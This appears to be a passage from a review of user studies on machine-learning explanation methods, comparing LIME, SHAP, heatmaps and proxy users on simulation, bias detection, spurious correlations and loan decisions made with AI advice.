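| Decision Boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 | +3.8 | +0.3 |

LIME beat Prototype by 8 points in forward simulation and lost to it by 4 in counterfactual simulation. These results are too uncertain to establish a reversal between tasks, because each method's figure on each task has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. LIME's lead changed by 13 points between tasks, with a 95 per cent interval from about −6 to 32 if we treat the four figures as independent. The table also reports 20 tests, so one or two significant results could easily be due to chance.

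Even a clear reversal between the forward and counterfactual tests could have been caused by when people saw the explanations, rather than by the task itself. In the forward test, people studied 16 explained examples and then predicted new cases from memory, with no explanations on the screen. In the counterfactual test, they could see the explanation beside each case. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype may help only when people can see it next to the input.

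An explanation can be true and still useless for a what-if question. In one of their examples, the classifier gave a positive label to a sentence that called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor's explanation was that this word was enough for a positive label. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, the label became negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it could not help people predict this.

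### A clearer reversal between LIME and SHAP

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, found that people did better with LIME on one task and with SHAP on another. In the what-if task, people saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and judged whether making it longer would raise the price. In the data-error task, they judged whether someone had filled in missing ages in a model's training data with the average, 38, for some people with high incomes.

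Each task had 80 participants, 20 for each kind of explanation. Chen and colleagues also trained proxy users on the same questions:

| Explanation | What-if: people | What-if: proxy | Data error: people | Data error: proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69% | 99.7% | 48% | 76% |
| SHAP | 41% | 65% | 67% | 100% |
| GAM | 46% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| None | 49% | 60% | 41% | 67% |

People using LIME scored 28 points higher than people using SHAP on what-if questions and 19 points lower on data errors. Both differences were statistically significant.

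SHAP fails at the what-if task because it can give a feature the same score whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose the price depends on length *L* as $30 - (L - 12)^2$, and lengths are spread evenly between 7 and 17. The price is 29 at lengths of both 11 and 13, and the average price is about 21.7, so SHAP gives length a score of +7.3 in both cases. But making the item slightly longer raises the price at 11 and lowers it at 13. A straight line fitted close to each case slopes up at 11 and down at 13, and LIME's score roughly follows that slope. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods have this problem.

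It is less clear why SHAP did better on data errors. A model trained on the faulty data can learn that people aged exactly 38 tend to have high incomes. Participants saw plots of the scores for 1,000 people, and a plot of SHAP scores against age could show something odd at 38. LIME's simple local fit may smooth it out.

The two tasks used different models and data, and people saw scores for a single item in one task and a plot of 1,000 cases in the other. We therefore can't be sure how much of the reversal came from the tasks themselves, although the calculation gives a reason for the what-if result that doesn't depend on the format.

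For furniture, LIME and SHAP each gave two numbers, so neither was sparser, and they aim for different kinds of faithfulness. This result is therefore also not a reversal between faithful and sparse explanations.

The studies by Hase and Bansal and by Chen and colleagues conflict less than Nofshin and colleagues suggest when they cite them as finding different methods best for counterfactual simulation. Chen and colleagues did not test Prototype, and its 4-point lead over LIME in Hase and Bansal's study could easily be due to chance.

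### How well a proxy user forecasts people's results

Chen and colleagues built their proxy users to help researchers decide which explanations are worth testing on people. They generate many questions, each with the same information a participant would see, and label them with the correct answers. They then train a separate neural network for each kind of explanation and test it on new questions. If the network cannot learn to answer them, the explanation probably lacks the information people would need.

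In the what-if and data-error tasks, the proxies correctly predicted which explanations would help people. They were much more accurate than people, so Chen and colleagues advise using them only to find large differences between explanations. With LIME, the proxies scored 99.7 per cent, which shows that the explanations contain the answer, but a typical participant still got nearly a third of the questions wrong.

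Their third comparison, on forward simulation, is weaker. They compared the proxies' results with Hase and Bansal's results for people, and in both, LIME ranked first, Anchor second and no explanation last. But the human figures are averages across forward and counterfactual simulation on census records. In the forward test, people also had to work from memory, while the proxies were given an explanation of the case they were predicting. LIME's explanation included its own estimate of the model's output, so the proxies could have copied that estimate.

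Proxies like these are poorly suited to comparing short and long explanations. In pilot studies, people struggled with the what-if task when items had three or more features, so Chen and colleagues used only two. A neural network could probably handle a third feature easily. Nofshin and colleagues had to limit their proxy's arithmetic before short explanations gave it any advantage.

The pilots also showed that instructions can change how people use an explanation, an effect that a proxy trained only on the numbers would not have captured. When the instructions defined positive and negative scores in detail, many participants assumed that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. Chen and colleagues then shortened the definition so that people would learn from feedback instead.

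A proxy may also do well without using the explanation. In forward simulation, the proxy given no explanation reached 89 per cent after 1,000 training examples, because it could learn the classifier's behaviour from the inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises a similar concern that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanations they are meant to test.

### The same task with different images

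The best method can change even when the task stays the same. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six heatmap methods on three image classifiers. They collected data online from 1,150 people, and each main analysis included about 240 of them, 30 for each method.

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two families of leaves that look alike to non-experts. The third told kit foxes from red foxes and often confused them. People saw five images with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. Averaging the three tests gives these accuracies, with an asterisk where Colin and colleagues found a significant improvement over no heatmap:

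| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| Gradient-Input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |

People who saw Grad-CAM did 17 points better than people who saw Saliency with huskies and wolves, but 2 points worse with leaves. The 2-point difference is too small to show that Saliency is better for leaves, but Grad-CAM's large advantage did not appear on that task. No method helped with the foxes.

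Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, also found that a comparison can depend on which examples are explained. They asked 46 people with technical training to predict how a model would classify house prices. LIME and SHAP worked about equally well at first. When they added explanations of misclassified and counterfactual examples, people using LIME predicted better.

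#### What "bias detection" measured

Colin and colleagues call the husky and wolf setting "bias detection", but they gave participants a forward simulation task, as in the other two settings. They did not ask participants whether the classifier was biased or what it relied on.

A good score is still only indirect evidence that people noticed the background. The classifier got half of the images wrong, so someone who looked only at the animal would have been right about half the time. But in Baer and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the people who predicted well with a fully faithful heatmap could not name the right rule. A compliance officer's problem is also different, because she already knows which feature to look for and needs to find out whether the model used it.

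Grad-CAM's success is weak evidence that people need smooth explanations, in which neighbouring pixels get similar values, to detect bias. The study used a different task and did not vary smoothness separately from the method's other properties. Grad-CAM may have done well because snow and grass cover large areas, which suit its broad patches. Leaves differ in small details such as veins and edges, and three of the four methods that colour individual pixels did at least as well as Grad-CAM on them.

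### Whether metrics and ratings pick the most useful method

Colin and colleagues found that Deletion, the faithfulness metric based on removing pixels, did not predict which heatmaps would help people. Some of the least useful methods had some of the best Deletion scores.

This does not show that faithfulness is unimportant. Each setting had only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Deletion is also a doubtful measure, since Picard and colleagues found that its rankings change with the filler. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that such metrics can be inconsistent from one heatmap to another. In the experiments described in the previous section, people's accuracy fell when researchers lowered faithfulness directly.

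Colin and colleagues also measured each heatmap's complexity by how much a standard image format could compress it. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. The failures corresponded most closely to how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A heatmap that highlights the ears of both kinds of fox shows people where to look, but not which feature of the ears matters. If that is the problem, making the heatmap more faithful or simpler will not solve it.

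*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics, ratings and performance in one study of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 image classes, participants saw three heatmaps and estimated how often the classifier was right. They also judged which of six more images it would classify correctly.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
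|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Metrics on which it scored best, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM was best for the tasks, although its lead was small and its advantage over Guided Backpropagation on single images was not significant. Guided Backpropagation scored best on most metrics. Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly.

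The number of metrics favouring each method depends on which metrics the researchers included. Three of the seven measured faithfulness, and they disagreed. Deletion favoured Guided Backpropagation, while Insertion, which adds the important pixels back to a blurred image, favoured Grad-CAM. The two complexity metrics also seemed to disagree, but the researchers may have misread one of them. Kares and colleagues take a low "sparseness" score to mean a concise heatmap, but in Quantus, the software they used, this score is a Gini index, which is higher when importance is concentrated in fewer pixels. If a high score means a concise heatmap, Guided Backpropagation is the most concise on both metrics.

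Kares and colleagues then asked whether people made better estimates for classes whose heatmaps had better scores. The results were mixed and often surprising. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for instance, people did better on classes with less stable heatmaps. But there were only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes. If a class was easy to judge and happened to have unstable heatmaps, instability would appear to help.

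They suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most, but acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive. Their study had no audit task. Four metrics favoured Guided Backpropagation, and among people who saw it, better scores on three of them were associated with better estimates of accuracy. However, people who saw Grad-CAM made better estimates overall.

Ratings are also a poor substitute for performance. Hase and Bansal's participants rated LIME and Composite highest, but Composite did not clearly improve their predictions. On text, rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so any link is probably weak. Some researchers still rely on ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave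 enough information and made them trust the classifier.

### An ideal heatmap without a clear benefit

If existing heatmaps fail because they contain too little information, a heatmap designed to reveal the answer should help. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with 42 people who had experience with machine learning. Each person did two tasks with the same kind of heatmap.

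In one task, people chose which of two models meant to detect trains and buses would do better on particular images. One of the models had been trained on mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. In the other task, counterfactual simulation, people predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output.

For model selection, the difference between the two ideal heatmaps always indicated the right answer. For the blurring task, the ideal heatmap highlighted the vehicle if the model had detected one and was a random scatter otherwise. This was only a hint about the answer, because detecting a vehicle made it possible, but not certain, that a blur would change the output. Participants were not told these rules.

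| Heatmap | When people saw it | Model selection | Effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68% | 57% |
| SmoothGrad | Training only | 80% | 65% |
| SmoothGrad | Training and test | 49% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | Training only | 69% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | Training and test | 67% | 58% |
| Ideal | Training only | 72% | 54% |
| Ideal | Training and test | 76% | 68% |

No heatmap, not even the ideal one, significantly improved performance in either task, but each group had only five to seven people. In model selection, the ideal heatmap's advantage during the test was 8 points, with an interval from about −5 to 21. This interval is probably too narrow, because it appears to have been calculated as if 90 answers from six people came from 90 different people. The study therefore can't rule out a large benefit. The questions may also have been too coarse, which *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic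 error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) gives as a possible reason for null results in earlier studies.

People's written descriptions of the models are more informative. In the blurring task, five of the six people without heatmaps noticed that blurring never changed the output when the model had detected no train or bus. Only three of the 24 people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM mentioned this. One person with Grad-CAM instead thought the model looked for streaks of similar colour. As with the apartment prices in the previous section, the explanations may have distracted people from something simpler.

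The ideal heatmap did help people describe the models they were comparing. Five of the 12 people who saw it mentioned that one model mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 1 of the 6 without heatmaps. Im and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed this error without realising how important it was for choosing a model.

### Why the best method does not reveal the best property

Most of these comparisons cannot show which property made a method useful, because the methods differ in several ways at once. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for describing heatmap methods, lists possible differences such as how many unnecessary features a heatmap highlights and whether its visible pattern matches the features' actual importance.

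Some differences between the methods are unrelated to the properties in the theory. Kares and colleagues displayed Grad-CAM over a clear photograph, LIME over a faint one and Guided Backpropagation with no photograph behind it. They acknowledge that this may partly explain Grad-CAM's success, although all participants could also see the original image above the heatmap. In Hase and Bansal's study, Prototype was a separate classifier with its own explanations, so people who used it were predicting the behavior of a different model from people who used LIME.

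If a bank's staff answer more what-if questions correctly with LIME than with SHAP on the bank's own model, the bank has a good reason to use LIME for that task, even if it doesn't know which property makes LIME better. But it can't learn from this comparison whether to show eight features or two. For that, it would have to keep the method fixed and vary the number of features, which none of these studies did.

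## Studies of people checking models for bias and forbidden features

Participants in the alien experiment knew which measurement the law banned. A compliance officer at a bank may know that she is looking for gender, or her manager may have asked only whether anything is wrong with the model. Even a model that never receives gender can discriminate through a substitute, a permitted feature correlated with the forbidden one, such as an applicant's postcode or university.

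### Asking whether race changed a prediction

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge a model that used race openly. The model predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend from their race, age, current charge and criminal history. Its training data came from Broward County, Florida, and had a known racial bias. Each worker judged predictions for six defendants and saw one kind of explanation throughout:

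| Explanation | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Influence | How heavily the model weighs each feature, as plus and minus signs |
| Demographic | How often past defendants in each category reoffended or did not |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's details would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | What happened to past defendants with the same or similar details |

Workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly. For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the prediction. Workers rated these two predictions less fair than the other four, and the gap was significantly larger with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations.

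The sensitivity explanation answers the officer's question in words. In one example, it states that the model would have predicted no reoffending if a defendant called Nolan had been Caucasian. The influence explanation also shows that the model uses race, but it describes the model as a whole, and its plus and minus signs are too coarse for a worker to calculate whether race decided Nolan's prediction.

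However, the sensitivity explanation mentions race only when the defendant's race changes the prediction, which was rare. Dodge and colleagues found 23 such defendants among about 1,000 test cases, all close to the model's threshold, and showed workers more of them than a random sample would have included. An officer who picked cases at random would have to read about 30 sensitivity explanations for an even chance of seeing race mentioned, but would see it in the first influence explanation she read. The influence explanation is therefore better for checking whether the model gives race any weight, and the sensitivity explanation for checking whether race changed a particular person's result.

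Fairness ratings are also an imperfect measure of whether people noticed a problem. About a third of the workers thought using race to predict crime was fair or had no view either way. These workers did not rate the biased model as less fair than a version trained on data adjusted to reduce the bias. They may have noticed that the model used race and not minded. A bank that wants to know whether its auditors can detect the use of race should ask them whether the model used race, not whether it is fair.

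Dodge and colleagues conclude that sensitivity explanations are the most effective at exposing the racial bias, but only for people who object to using race. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a difference between sensitivity and influence explanations. Their planned test found no sign that the effect of the explanation depended on both the model's bias and whether race had decided the case (*p* = 0.66). The result became significant (*p* = 0.03) only after they added people's prior views to the analysis and dropped terms step by step, which makes a false positive more likely.

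### Explanations that agree with the model but hide race

The officer in these examples can trust that the explanation would mention race if the model used it. But *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed that an explanation can agree with nearly all of a model's outputs without mentioning race, even though the model uses it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use when it advises judges on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. One of its rules labelled certain African American men as risky if they did not pay rent.

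They also built three explanations of this model, each a short list of if-then rules that imitated its outputs. An algorithm searched for rules that agreed with the model as often as possible, while including or leaving out whichever features the researchers chose. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

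| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The second and fourth rows differ by less than one percentage point in agreement but by 78 points in trust. Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be chance, but the difference between the groups that saw race and gender and those that didn't is too large for that. The reasons students wrote down were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most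 of them still trusted a model whose explanation left race out.

The students may have been more alert to race and gender than other people would be, because the researchers had already asked them which features to ban. This makes the result more worrying for an auditor, since even people who knew what to look for approved the model when the explanation left out those features.

#### Why agreement with outputs is too weak

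Lakkaraju and Bastani measure faithfulness as the share of cases in which the explanation gives the same output as the model. They prove that an explanation can reach 100 per cent on this measure and still name the wrong feature. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data, and the law forbids only $x_2$. The model outputs yes when $x_2 \ge 0$, but according to the explanation it outputs yes when $x_1 \ge 0$. The explanation matches the model for everyone in the data. An officer who could run the model on an invented person would find the error by changing $x_2$ alone.

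Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but an explanation can omit features the model uses and still match most of its predictions. In the bail data, an explanation without race and gender matched 98 per cent of the model's predictions, either because the other features carried enough information about race and gender or because race and gender decided few cases. Dodge and colleagues' reoffending model illustrates the second possibility. Changing race reversed the prediction for only about 2 per cent of defendants, so an explanation that treated everyone as the same race could agree with the model for the other 98 per cent.

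Choosing different test points would expose some of these explanations. An explanation that uses a substitute for gender may make no errors on real applicants, but it will make some on invented applicants whose gender is changed while everything else stays fixed. Even with invented applicants, an average can hide a small error, so it is more useful for an auditor to check whether the explanation correctly predicts what happens when only the forbidden feature changes.

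Letting auditors ask for such a comparison may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more of the students an interactive version that could answer questions about how the model treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to estimate how well this works, but the interactive version does let auditors bring a missing feature back into the explanation.

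### Faults that nobody has announced

An officer has to think of race before she can ask about it, and many faults are harder to predict. A model trained on X-rays might learn to associate a hospital's printed tag with a certain diagnosis because that hospital treats sicker patients. Researchers call the tag a spurious signal because it predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the disease.

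Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether heatmaps would help people notice such a fault. They first trained a classifier on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest, and it could tell the backgrounds apart with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures with no animal. Heatmaps from many methods highlighted the background, which confirmed that they contained evidence of the fault.

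Then 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the classifier. These are the median ratings for three of the classifiers:

| Heatmap | No fault | Relies on the background | Trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
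| Saliency | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

People rejected the classifier that relied on the background less firmly than the other faulty classifiers. Their ratings varied widely, and some would still have recommended selling it. Most noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, so the failure was partly in not treating this as a reason to stop the sale.

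Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels mainly because its outputs were wrong, not because of its heatmaps. Checking outputs doesn't expose a classifier that relies on the background, since it can name every breed correctly as long as each dog appears in its usual setting. Everyone in the study saw a heatmap, so we can't tell how people would have rated the classifiers without one.

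#### What happened when people knew what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a group that saw no explanations and varied whether participants knew about the possible fault. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers planted signals in training images, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to an image switched the output to the linked class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

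Participants again rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the output, and some saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a model's output depends on a concept chosen by the user. To test for hospital tags, for example, the user collects images that contain tags. TCAV finds the pattern of activity inside the model that separates these images from others, then checks whether strengthening that pattern raises the score for a given class.

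The table gives median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations they tested are ineffective when people don't know about the signal in advance.

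The medians support a slightly different reading. Without explanations or a warning, people gave both models a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, so the explanations seem to have raised some doubt about it. The warning did not widen this gap. People who used TCAV rated both models one point lower after a warning, which suggests they became more suspicious in general rather than better at telling the models apart. However, a median on a five-point scale is coarse and could hide a change in the gap.

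#### Why heatmaps can miss a fault or invent one

A heatmap can highlight a hospital tag only if the image contains one, so an officer who inspects only untagged X-rays will see nothing unusual, however faithful the heatmaps are. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise choosing images with the suspected signal and requesting a heatmap for the class linked to it. The other two methods have a similar limitation. A TCAV user has to think of testing for tags, and someone looking at influential training images has to start from a tagged image and notice that the top results are tagged too.

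The researchers also measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The score they used is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For images that contained a tag, the results were:

| Heatmap | Hand X-rays: faulty model | Hand X-rays: sound model | Dogs: faulty model | Dogs: sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
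| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Reliable heatmaps would give high scores for the faulty model and low scores for the sound one, which ignores the tag. For dogs, the two scores are almost the same, and with Saliency the sound model's is higher. An officer who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the model relied on it. A heatmap that highlights too much would therefore be a poor audit tool, even though an explanation that leaves nothing out seems safer to someone worried about missing a feature.

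The blurred background was harder still. No heatmap scored above 0.35 for a model that relied on blur, even though the researchers knew about the blur and used images that contained it. TCAV also struggled with it. An accurate heatmap might show only that the background mattered, without showing that blur was the reason, because blur isn't an object that a person can recognise when it's highlighted.

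One part of the argument is weaker. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of untagged images from sound and faulty models, reasoning that similar heatmaps would give an officer no cause for concern. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. Even so, an officer usually has no sound copy of the model to compare with and would not know whether a difference came from a fault or from ordinary variation between models.

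*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this ability. Such a score can identify explanations that contain the evidence, but in the study with the dog-breed classifiers, some people still recommended the model even though the heatmaps contained the evidence.

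### A substitute for gender

Sometimes the officer knows that gender is forbidden and has a faithful list of everything the model uses, but gender isn't on the list. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared this case with one in which gender was on the list.

The researchers took real records of small loans and added an invented gender for each borrower, so that men repaid on time more often than women. One version of the model received the borrower's gender, while the other instead received the borrower's university, which in some cases was a women's college. Both versions were biased against women. Among every ten applicants shown, the model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time but only two of the five women.

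The 350 participants saw the model's prediction for each applicant and then gave their own. Some also saw a bar chart showing how much each displayed feature had pushed the model towards "complete" or "late". The bars were accurate because they came from the model's weights, but the chart left out some features the model used. Participants were told nothing about fairness until they had judged the first ten applicants.

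When the model used gender, people who saw explanations were significantly more likely to recognise that it was unfair. When it used university, explanations did not significantly change how fair people thought it was. Goyal and colleagues did not directly test whether these two effects differed. A smaller sample does not explain the non-significant university result, because that comparison had 231 people and the gender comparison had 119.

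The explanation of the university model showed everything about how the model used university. Participants could see that a women's college counted against an applicant, but they lacked the link between the college and gender, which is a fact about the applicants rather than the model. Some participants took the bar in the chart as evidence about the college itself. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts.

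This case also shows a limit of the forbidden-feature task as Nofshin and colleagues define it. Removing gender cannot change the output of a model that never receives it, so the model passes even if it rejects applicants from women's colleges. To find this kind of discrimination, an officer needs to compare outcomes for men and women and know which features are correlated with gender. A more faithful explanation would not provide that information, and a shorter one could leave out the university.

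### Noticing unfairness and deciding fairly

Recognising that a model was unfair did not lead participants in Goyal and colleagues' study to make fairer decisions. The researchers measured fairness by dividing the share of women a participant expected to repay by the share of men. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and the model's ratio was about 0.67. Explanations lowered participants' ratio whether the model used gender or university, because people who saw explanations expected fewer women to repay.

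People who saw gender in the explanation were better at detecting the bias but also followed it more. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Some participants wrote that they had ignored gender, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to favour her or stay neutral, but there were too few of these participants to reverse the overall effect.

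Explanations also made participants' predictions more accurate. But the researchers had built the data so that gender predicted repayment, which meant that a participant who copied the bias would be right more often. A bank that judged explanations only by its loan officers' accuracy might choose explanations that led them to treat women worse.

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the model had favoured men. Some people who saw the university version also learned which colleges were mostly attended by women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. The table summarises the significant changes, with the university results for people who received both pieces of information:

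| Comparison | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations against none, before anyone heard about the bias | More people saw the unfairness, but decisions became less equal | No clear change in perceived fairness, but decisions became less equal |
| After against before the information, without explanations | No clear change | More people saw the unfairness, with no clear change in equality |
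| After against before the information, with explanations | No clear change in perceived fairness or equality, though people accepted more women | More people saw the unfairness, and decisions became more equal |
| Explanations and information against neither | More people saw the unfairness, with no clear change in equality | More people saw the unfairness, with no clear change in equality |

People who had both explanations and information about the bias did not make significantly more equal decisions than people who had neither (fourth row). Most of the apparent benefit of combining the two (third row) came from undoing the harm from explanations alone.

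The effect of the information is also uncertain because every participant received some of it. Before judging the second set of applicants, participants also answered questions about whether the model was fair to different genders. Those questions, or practice at the task, could have changed their decisions. A group that judged both sets without any information about the bias would have helped separate these effects.

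Goyal and colleagues describe two other experiments that also give reason not to treat perceived fairness as a measure of fair decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations highlighting protected features made people see a model as less fair. People who saw it as less fair overrode its recommendations more often, even when this made the decisions less fair. Wang and colleagues found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions, and that the effect remained after both the explanations and the model's predictions were taken away.

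In Schoeffer and colleagues' study, participants who saw unfairness rejected more of the model's advice, while participants in Goyal and colleagues' study saw unfairness and followed more of it. In both cases, people had learned something true about the model but did not know which of its recommendations to change. For example, a loan officer who sees that a model gives gender a negative weight can learn that it is biased against women, but she still won't know which of the rejected women would have repaid.

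## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

A loan officer already has the model's recommendation when she makes her decision, unlike someone doing forward simulation. An explanation therefore improves her decisions only if it helps her tell when to follow the recommendation and when to reject it.

Suppose the model is right in a share *p* of cases. The officer's overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p \, A_{\text{right}} + (1 - p) \, A_{\text{wrong}}$$

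where $A_{\text{right}}$ is her accuracy when the recommendation is right and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is her accuracy when it is wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, her rate of overreliance is $1 - A_{\text{wrong}}$. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive raises $A_{\text{right}}$ and lowers $A_{\text{wrong}}$. If the model is right 84 per cent of the time, each point she gains on right recommendations makes up for about five points lost on wrong ones. Her overall accuracy can therefore stay the same, or even rise, while she gets much worse at catching the model's mistakes.

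A faithful explanation can still make people more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. Suppose a model wrongly recommends approving a loan, mainly because of the applicant's income, and the explanation truthfully gives income the largest weight. If the loan officer knows that the applicant has just lost their job, she can see that the recommendation relies on an outdated income. If she doesn't know, high income seems like a good reason to approve the loan, and she may follow the model more readily than she would have without the explanation.

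### Predicting the AI's answer and making the decision

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from forward simulation carry over to decisions. They call forward simulation a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the real one.

Both experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people made this judgment themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no help.

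People who received explanations saw one format for half of the meals and a second format for the other half. One format showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had identified. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and the explanation could show why. In one case, the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

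| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy when the explanation contained a mistake | 40% | 41% |
| Predicting the AI: people who preferred this format | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: people who preferred this format | 37% | 63% |

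People predicted the AI equally well with both formats, but they caught more of its mistakes with the photographs. Most people who made the decisions nevertheless preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients. A bank choosing between these formats would see no difference if it tested forward simulation, and would choose the one that led to more overreliance if it asked its loan officers which they preferred.

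One task produced a tie and the other a difference, so performance did not reverse between the tasks. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results, but they did not test whether the gap between the formats differed between the tasks. The photographs' advantage is also small overall. By the formula above, 78 and 63 per cent combine to about 74 per cent, and 81 and 48 per cent to about 73.

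People who saw explanations were right more often than people who saw only the recommendation (74 against 68 per cent). The reported significance overstates the evidence for this gain, because the test appears to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person. The simulated AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so people with explanations did about as well as they would have by copying it.

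Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can make their own decision without looking at it. People in the proxy task rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding than the photographs. People making decisions may have skipped that effort and accepted the recommendation. Eleven people who thought aloud while deciding gave opinions closer to those from the proxy task, and eight of them preferred the photographs. Talking may have made them study the explanations, but eight out of eleven could easily be chance.

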